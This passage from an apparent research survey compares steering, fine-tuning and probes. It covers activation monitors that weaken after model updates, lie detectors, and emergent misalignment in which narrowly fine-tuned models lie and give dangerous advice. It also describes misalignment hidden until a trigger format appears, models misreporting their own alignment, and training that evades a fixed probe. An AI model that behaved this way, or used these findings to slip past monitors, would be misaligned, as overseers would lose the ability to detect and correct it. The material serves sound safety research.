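Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested a wider range of updates on two chat models, using four kinds of probe at six layers, with up to 1,000 labeled examples per probe. The updates included quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory; LoRA fine-tuning, with the add-on kept separate or merged into the weights; and QLoRA, which trains LoRA on a quantized model. The table shows the results for probes that were left unchanged when the model was updated.

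| Update | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three types | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1–3% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA, merged | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

A company that fine-tunes its model to control one behavior may weaken the probe that detects another. The risk depended heavily on what the probe detects. Across all updates, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57 percent of cases for probes that detect private information, 36 percent for harmful requests, 21 percent for high-stakes situations and 8 percent for requests that a model should refuse. The practical loss was larger than the fall in AUC suggests. For harmful requests, the median fall in AUC was only 0.024, but recall at a 1 percent false-positive rate fell by 10 points.

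Duan and Tsatsos largely agree on the prompts they share, although Duan found more damage overall, after much lighter fine-tuning. Duan's most stable probe, the one for requests to refuse, was trained and tested on XSTest, which Tsatsos also used. The choice of layers may explain some of the remaining difference, since Duan counted every layer tested, while Tsatsos picked layers where the classes were easy to separate. How well a probe works after an update seems to depend on what it detects, so a company can't assume that all its probes still work because one does.

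Most stale probes could be repaired without labels. Duan ran the same unlabeled prompts through the original and updated models and fitted a matrix $A$ that maps a new activation $h'$ back to the old one, so that $Ah' \approx h$. The unchanged probe then computed its score as $w \cdot Ah' + b$. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, under a lenient criterion that required a probe only to recover half of its lost AUC or exceed 0.70. But the probes for private information and harmful requests returned to about their original AUCs, so the activations evidently still contained the distinction, in a different direction. A company can use this repair only if it can still run the original model.

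### Training on text the model didn't write

Most detectors in earlier sections were trained on conversations written by people or by other models. A lie detector trained this way might learn to recognize lies in that text but miss those of the model it monitors. Text that the monitored model produced is called on-policy, and all other text is off-policy.

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested whether on-policy examples would solve this problem. They asked models a question neutrally, asked it again under pressure, and looked for answers that contradicted the first one. GPT-5 then reviewed the cases and changed about a quarter of the labels. Hopkins and colleagues trained Gemma 3 models with LoRA to say whether they had lied, using about 5,000 examples at a time.

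The detectors' AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in training, but leveled off between 0.70 and 0.75 on other kinds, barely better than asking the model without any training. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and combining more datasets didn't help with new kinds of lie. A detector trained on cases where a model pretended it couldn't read pictures made of text also recognized deliberate mistakes in chess, but detectors trained on factual lies failed on role-play. On-policy data was therefore not enough to make detectors work reliably on new kinds of lie. The experiment had no matched set of off-policy examples, so we can't tell how much the on-policy data helped.

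Linear probes trained on artificial examples have done better. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) trained probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and on simple role-play, then tested them on more realistic deception by Llama-3.3-70B, such as concealing insider trading. The probes reached AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set for a 1 percent false-positive rate on unrelated chats, they caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers. But unrelated chats are easy to distinguish from deception, and the results of Tsatsos suggest that honest answers about suspicious subjects would cause more false alarms. The two studies of deception also used different models and lies, so they can't show that probes generalize better than fine-tuned detectors.

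The table lists the main sources of variation for each method and the effect of additional labels.

| What changes | Steering vector | Fine-tuning | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | About a third of multiple-choice questions moved the wrong way | Answers to the same question can differ between runs | False alarms on harmless prompts that sound harmful |
| Concept | 3 to 50% of questions moved the wrong way, depending on the behavior | Standard deviation between seeds from 0.07 to 18 points, depending on the task | Large AUC losses after updates in 8 to 57% of cases, depending on the target |
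| Seed | None for a difference of means, but the choice of pairs matters below about 100 | Differences of 8 points even with 59,107 examples | None for logistic regression on fixed data |
| Model version | Function and task vectors work on some models and fail on others | Reuse of add-ons not tested in these studies | Little change after quantization, frequent losses after LoRA |
| Do more labels help? | Up to 100 or 150 pairs, but not without a shared direction | Only weakly against seed variation, but they help in choosing the learning rate | Yes, if they come from the new setting; realignment after an update needs none |

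## Side-effect tests: what else each method changes in the model

Changing one behavior of a model usually changes others too. In the experiments above, query steering rerouted attention and hurt math performance, CLAS and LoRA probably taught models to refuse harmless requests, and full fine-tuning on code hurt everyday reasoning more than LoRA did. A fair comparison of these side effects requires the methods to change the target behavior by the same amount, because any of them does more damage when applied more strongly.

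Which of two methods scores higher can depend on how strongly the model is steered. In Heyman and Vandeputte's personality tests on Qwen2.5-7B, the one-layer vector that imitates a prompt clearly beat the difference of means when the text had to be as coherent as a prompted model's. When a coherence of 80 out of 100 was enough, the difference of means was slightly ahead, 74.8 to 71.6.

### Preference and utility on one scale

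In *Why Steering Works* (2026), Xu, Wu and colleagues put steering, LoRA and direct weight training on the same scale. Each method changes a step of the form $Wh + b$ inside the model, and a multiplier $m$ sets how much of the change to apply:

$$(W + m\,\Delta W)\,h + (b + m\,\Delta b)$$

Steering changes only $b$, LoRA changes only $W$, and weight training changes both. At $m = 0$ the model is the original one.

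They then measured two things with pairs of answers to the same question, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review. Let $P_+$ and $P_-$ be the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers. Preference is how strongly the model favors the target concept, and utility is how likely it is to write a valid answer of either kind:

$$\text{preference} = \log\frac{P_+}{P_-}, \qquad \text{utility} = \log\frac{P_+ + P_-}{1 - P_+ - P_-}$$

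Suppose, with invented figures, that $P_+$ is 0.135 and $P_-$ is 0.050. Preference is then 1 and utility about −1.5. If a strong push lowers the probabilities to 0.018 and 0.0009, preference rises to 3 and utility falls to about −4. The positive review is now 20 times as likely as the negative one, but much less likely than it was before the push. Utility here covers only these two answers, so a model that switched to other, equally good answers would also appear to lose utility.

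On Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, the curves had much the same shape for all three methods. Preference rose in proportion to $m$ at first, then leveled off. Utility was highest near $m = 0$ and fell in both directions before leveling off.

Xu and colleagues explain the loss of utility by where the activations end up. In ordinary use, activations stay close to a thin region of the activation space, called a manifold, and the later layers can reliably process only activations from that region. A large push moves an activation out of it. They describe how usable the activation remains by

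$$D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m - m_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}$$

where $m_0$ is the push at which the activation lies on the manifold, and $L$ and $p$ set how fast it becomes unusable. Utility then depends on $m$ only through $D(m)$, while preference contains the product $m\,D(m)$. With $m_0 = 0$, $L = 4$ and $p = 1$, $D$ is 0.8 at $m = 1$, 0.5 at $m = 2$ and 0.2 at $m = 4$, so the product is 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8. Doubling the push from 2 to 4 would weaken the target behavior and damage the text as well.

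These formulas fit the measured curves closely, with an $R^2$ above 0.95 in most cases. But the preference formula has nine adjustable constants, since the positive and negative sides each have their own $m_0$, $L$ and $p$. Many other smooth formulas would probably fit equally well, so the fit is only weak evidence that activations leave such a region.

In two comparisons on ten AxBench concepts, a steering vector and a weight-based method happened to have the same concept score, and their overall scores were similar. On Gemma, a vector and a weight update both scored 1.85 out of 2 for the concept, and scored 1.65 and 1.62 overall. On Qwen, a vector and a LoRA both scored 1.74 for the concept and 1.64 overall. The training objective made a larger difference. Two Gemma vectors both scored 1.70 for the concept, while the one trained on plain responses scored 1.45 overall and the one trained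 with RePS scored 1.56. But Xu and colleagues intervened at a single layer, so their results don't show what happens when fine-tuning changes the whole model.

### Damage close to the target

Broad tests of ability can miss damage to behaviors closely related to the target. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish effects on fluency and unrelated abilities from effects on these related behaviors, which researchers have seldom measured. For example, a steering vector against sycophancy should stop a model from agreeing with users who are wrong, but it may also make the model contradict users who are right.

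*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compared a steering vector computed as the difference of means between labeled sycophantic and honest answers with ready-made vectors for doubtful or critical personas. Both reduced sycophancy in two models, but only the persona vectors kept the models accurate when the user was correct, even though they were made without sycophancy data.

Side effects also depend on where the vector is applied. *Steering at the Source* (2026) steered only a few attention heads that control style. This produced the intended persona with much less loss of coherence than adding a vector to the whole activation.

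Steering toward harmless aims can also weaken a model's safety behavior, as *Steering Externalities* (2026) and *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found.

### Less varied text

A steered model can write coherent text that barely varies between samples, which is a serious problem when the text is meant to train a detector. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered models to produce unfaithful, toxic, hallucinated and sycophantic responses, which safety-trained models rarely produce on their own. They computed each steering vector from 128 contrastive pairs and used 200 more examples for tuning. They generated text with two OLMo-2 models, of 7 and 32 billion weights, at ten steering strengths.

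They measured the range of vocabulary within each response and the variety across all responses. For the latter, they counted distinct four-word sequences and checked how much a compression program could shrink the text, since repetitive text shrinks more. Stronger steering consistently made the responses less diverse.

To test whether this loss of variety matters, Deshpande and colleagues replaced the real positive examples in a detector's training data with generated ones and fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the result. Steering produced a better detector than prompting on three of the four concepts. But only 41 of the 136 combinations of settings beat prompting, so a setting picked at random would probably have done worse. In the example they plot, the detector was best at a moderate steering strength. The harmonic mean of steering success, coherence and diversity predicted a detector's performance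 more consistently than success and coherence alone. Near-duplicates also harmed Tyagi and Heimersheim's spam probes. Deshpande and colleagues did not include a fine-tuned generator, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning would have narrowed the text more or less than steering did.

### Steering only when it is needed

Much of the harm from steering falls on requests that didn't need it. Conditional steering tries to avoid this by first checking whether the text calls for a push. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, multiply the strength by a gate between 0 and 1. For an ordinary steering vector $d$ with strength $\alpha$, the method amounts to

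$$h \leftarrow h + \sigma(w \cdot h + b)\,\alpha\,d$$

The gate is a linear probe, fit separately at each layer to distinguish texts with the unwanted behavior from ordinary control texts, using each text's average activation. To limit overfitting, the activations are first reduced to a few main components.

Suppose steering lowers accuracy on ordinary requests by 5 points, and the gate opens fully on 2 percent of them and stays shut on the rest. The average loss is then 0.1 points. But the method fails on every harmful text that the gate misses, so conditional steering needs enough labels to build both a good detector and a good vector.

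Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues found that the gate consistently improved the trade-off between removing toxicity and keeping general performance across several steering methods. It also did better than three earlier conditional methods. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a similar benefit from a system that predicts a steering strength for each personality trait. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the predicted strengths were close to zero and scores stayed the same or rose slightly. But learning when not to steer can take a lot of data. According to *FineSteer* (2026), the conditional method AlphaSteer needs 12,000 general queries to learn this, although such queries are easy to collect.

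### Narrow training, broad misconduct

Fine-tuning has a side effect that is harder to foresee. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on conversations in which the assistant answered coding requests with insecure code without warning the user. The model then lied about facts, praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They named this emergent misalignment. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not behave this way.

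The published rate depends heavily on which questions are asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the well-known 20 percent figure comes from eight questions the original team picked because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 percent.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open models on insecure and on secure code, with two random seeds each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion weights, became clearly more misaligned with both seeds when trained on insecure code. Three others did with one seed. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found the effect in four large models, two trained with LoRA and two through OpenAI's full-weight fine-tuning, so it isn't limited to LoRA.

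Other training data affects smaller models too. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models with LoRA on each of 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items about eight kinds of misconduct, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out test items on the same subject as the training data. If a model misbehaves at rate $r$ before training and $r'$ after it, their score is

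$$\frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A rise from 10 to 55 percent, for example, scores 0.5. The table shows averages over the datasets, with changes in ability and coherence in percentage points.

| Model | Misconduct score | Ability | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
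| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

When the same models were trained on good answers to the same prompts, the misconduct score stayed near zero, so the content of the answers caused the change, not fine-tuning itself. Part of Ministral's high score may reflect lost ability. Qwen3.8-27B may have avoided this change because LoRA modified the attention step in only 16 of its 64 layers. With one seed per combination, the order of models with similar scores is uncertain.

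Domingues and colleagues saw no clear link with model size, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67. The two results conflict less than they seem to. None of the eight models in the table has more than 70 billion weights, and after training on insecure code they gave misaligned answers to the original eight questions at an average rate of 0.00. The high scores came from other datasets, although insecure code did raise discrimination in these models by 0.18 on the same scale.

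Steering, like fine-tuning, can cause broad misconduct. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reproduced it with steering vectors computed from the difference between a fine-tuned model and the original model.

### Stopping early and hiding the problem

Stopping training early can prevent some of the damage. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each open model several times during its 40 or so updates and looked for the last version that was no more misaligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. In the seven runs with misalignment, this version had learned 93 percent of the coding task on average. For DeepSeek-V3.1, that version came at update 8, after about 1,000 of the 5,400 examples. With medical data, which is closer to real harm, stopping early avoided the spread of untruthful answers in 67 percent of cases.

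The last safe version is the last one without a statistically significant difference, so it could still have a small effect. An early-stopped Qwen3-235B also behaved much like the fully trained one under adversarial prompts. Changing the learning schedule was less useful. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tried several schedules and found no convincing example of a run that was better aligned at a similar training loss.

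Mixing harmless data into a fine-tuning set can hide misalignment from standard tests without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 percent of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. When a system prompt asked for the answer in a code-like format, the rate rose to 25.0 percent, and it was still 22.3 percent when only 20 percent of the mixture was insecure code.

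Asking a fine-tuned model about itself doesn't reliably reveal misalignment. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on six narrow datasets and asked each version whether a description of an aligned or a misaligned AI system fit it better. The versions trained on bad financial, medical and sports advice nearly always chose the misaligned system. Those trained on insecure code, security and legal data always chose the aligned one, although at least one of their ten answers was harmful for 65 to 97 percent of the questions. In a preliminary analysis, linear classifiers could detect harmful behavior from the activations of every version, so a probe might detect misalignment that a model doesn't report.

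### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data is harmless. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found this with common, benign datasets, though the effect was smaller than with harmful data. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA training on grade-school math still substantially reduced the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

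In one exception, from *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), benign LoRA training raised a small Llama model's refusal rate from 82 to 95 percent. Whether fine-tuning raises or lowers refusals appears to depend on the data and the model, so a developer has to measure refusals before and after each run, whatever its purpose.

### Persona vectors: steering after training or during it

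Steering can counteract some of these effects of fine-tuning. *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues, introduced a method that needs only a short description of a trait, such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. A language model answers questions under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to avoid it, and a judge model discards answers that don't fit, so nobody has to label answers by hand. The persona vector is the difference between the model's mean activations on the two groups of answers. Subtracting the vector after fine-tuning can suppress an unwanted trait, and adding it during fine-tuning can keep the model from learning the trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

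Adding a vector for the unwanted trait during training can reduce how much of the trait the weights learn, as a toy example shows. Let $s$ be how far the trained weights push activations toward the trait, and $m$ the push from the added vector. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(s + m - 3)^2$, so the training data fit best when the total push is 3. Without the vector, training ends at $s = 3$. With $m = 2$, it ends at $s = 1$, because the vector supplies the rest, and only $s$ remains when the vector is removed after training. With $m = 5$, training would push the weights away from the trait, to $s = -2$.

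*Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, a follow-up to *Persona Vectors*, compared the two uses of steering at equal effect. Training Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 recent facts, each phrased in 20 ways, taught it the facts but also made it hallucinate more. Each kind of steering was then set just strong enough to bring hallucination back to its original level.

| Model | Accuracy on the new facts |
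|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6% |
| Fine-tuned, no steering | 93% |
| Steered after fine-tuning | 37% |
| Steered during fine-tuning | 79% |

Steering after training also lowered MMLU accuracy substantially, while steering during training largely preserved it. This is probably because training can adapt the rest of the model to the vector, whereas a vector added later disturbs a model whose weights are already fixed. When the group used the same technique with harmless medical data, MMLU accuracy hardly changed, and sycophancy and hallucination fell from their normal levels to about zero.

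Steering during training can also stop the model from learning harmless traits, a side effect that MMLU doesn't detect. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, trained the same model on "evil" answers written entirely in capital letters. An ideal defense would block the malice and let the model learn the capitals. Without a defense, the model scored 91.9 out of 100 for "evil" and wrote 99.4 percent of its letters in capitals. Steering during training reduced the "evil" score to 37.5 and the share of capitals to 50.8 percent. Stronger steering blocked the malice almost completely, but it blocked the capitals too.

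Grant and colleagues compared this with inoculation prompting, in which the prompt asks for the unwanted trait during training and developers leave the request out afterwards. Inoculation prompting reduced "evil" to 31.5, with a similar loss in capitals. When models that already had the trait were trained further on "evil" data, the steered model scored 61.0 points lower than one trained without a defense, but the inoculated model scored only 0.7 points lower. The toy example predicts the steered model's drop, since $s$ moves to $3 - m$ wherever it starts. They also measured the training signal and found that the vector reversed the signal's component along the trait direction, so that it weakened the trait instead of strengthening it. Removing that component weakened the defense without eliminating it, so the reversal can be only part of the explanation.

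Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, tested several defenses on nine combinations of a wanted and an unwanted trait. Their own method, the inoculation adapter, is a LoRA that carries the unwanted trait during training and is then removed. Methods that suppressed the unwanted trait more also tended to keep less of the wanted one. Inoculation adapters had the best trade-offs on average, but the uncertainty was too large to show by how much. Among the other methods, a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs did worst. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that such a penalty makes it hard to learn harmless tasks that differ from what the model already does.

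### Training against a probe

A linear probe only reads activations, so it has no side effects on the model unless a developer uses its score as a training signal. That training could improve the model's behavior, or it could teach the model to continue the bad behavior without the probe detecting it, which would make the probe useless as a monitor.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested both possibilities. The researchers fitted probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless responses, had the model write its own answers, and trained a LoRA to lower the probe's score on them. If $z(h_t)$ is the score at token $t$, with positive values meaning harmful, the loss over $n$ tokens is

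$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \max\bigl(0,\ 1 + z(h_t)\bigr) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

A token with a score of 2 adds 3 to the sum, and a token with a score of −1 or less adds nothing. The KL term penalizes changes in how the model answers ordinary requests.

When the probe stayed fixed during training, its part of the loss fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 because the probe no longer detected it. Updating the probe after every change to the model reduced harmfulness much further. In a separate experiment on honesty, the share of honest answers under pressure rose from 47 to 63 percent with one linear probe and to 75 percent with several.

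The study also varied the number of labeled pairs on Mistral-7B. Training against updated probes gave a better balance of safety and general ability than steering at every dataset size. It also beat direct preference optimization with fewer than 5,000 pairs, and the two were about equal at 5,000. Labels therefore seem to help more when used for a probe than when used as preferences, at least for this model and behavior.

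However, the best versions of the trained models explicitly refused at most 1 percent of harmful requests. They often produced broken text instead, or reinterpreted the request. One answered a question about making a bomb with a recipe for a "bomb" chicken dish. General ability stayed within 5 percent of the original because the researchers selected versions that met this condition, and the ability tests contained only ordinary requests. The honesty training didn't produce broken text.

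Linear probes fitted after the training could still detect harmfulness, with AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before. For dishonesty, the AUC was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. These AUCs were measured on labeled texts like those used to fit the probes. They show that the model still represents the difference between harmful and harmless text, but they are weaker evidence that a probe would catch the model's own harmful answers. A developer who trains against a probe should still fit a new one afterwards, because the fixed probes became useless.

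### What developers can undo

Steering is the easiest method to reverse, since a developer only has to stop adding the vector. If they do this mid-conversation, however, the model's earlier steered answers remain in the context and can still influence what it writes next.

A LoRA in a separate file is just as easy to remove. If it has been merged into the weights, subtracting $BA$ restores the original weights, apart from small rounding errors. Full fine-tuning overwrites the weights, so reversing it requires a stored copy of the original model. With that copy, a developer can also undo part of the training by using $W + m\,\Delta W$ with $m$ between 0 and 1, as in the framework of Xu and colleagues, which makes the strength of fine-tuning adjustable, like that of steering.

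All of these steps also remove the behavior the training was meant to produce. Removing only the side effect is much harder. Subtracting the hallucination vector after fine-tuning made the model lose more than half of the facts it had just learned. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on up to 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code, and the misalignment still returned when a prompt resembled the coding data. A developer who finds such a problem late is better off retraining from the original weights, with fewer updates or a persona vector applied during training, than trying to repair the fine-tuned model.
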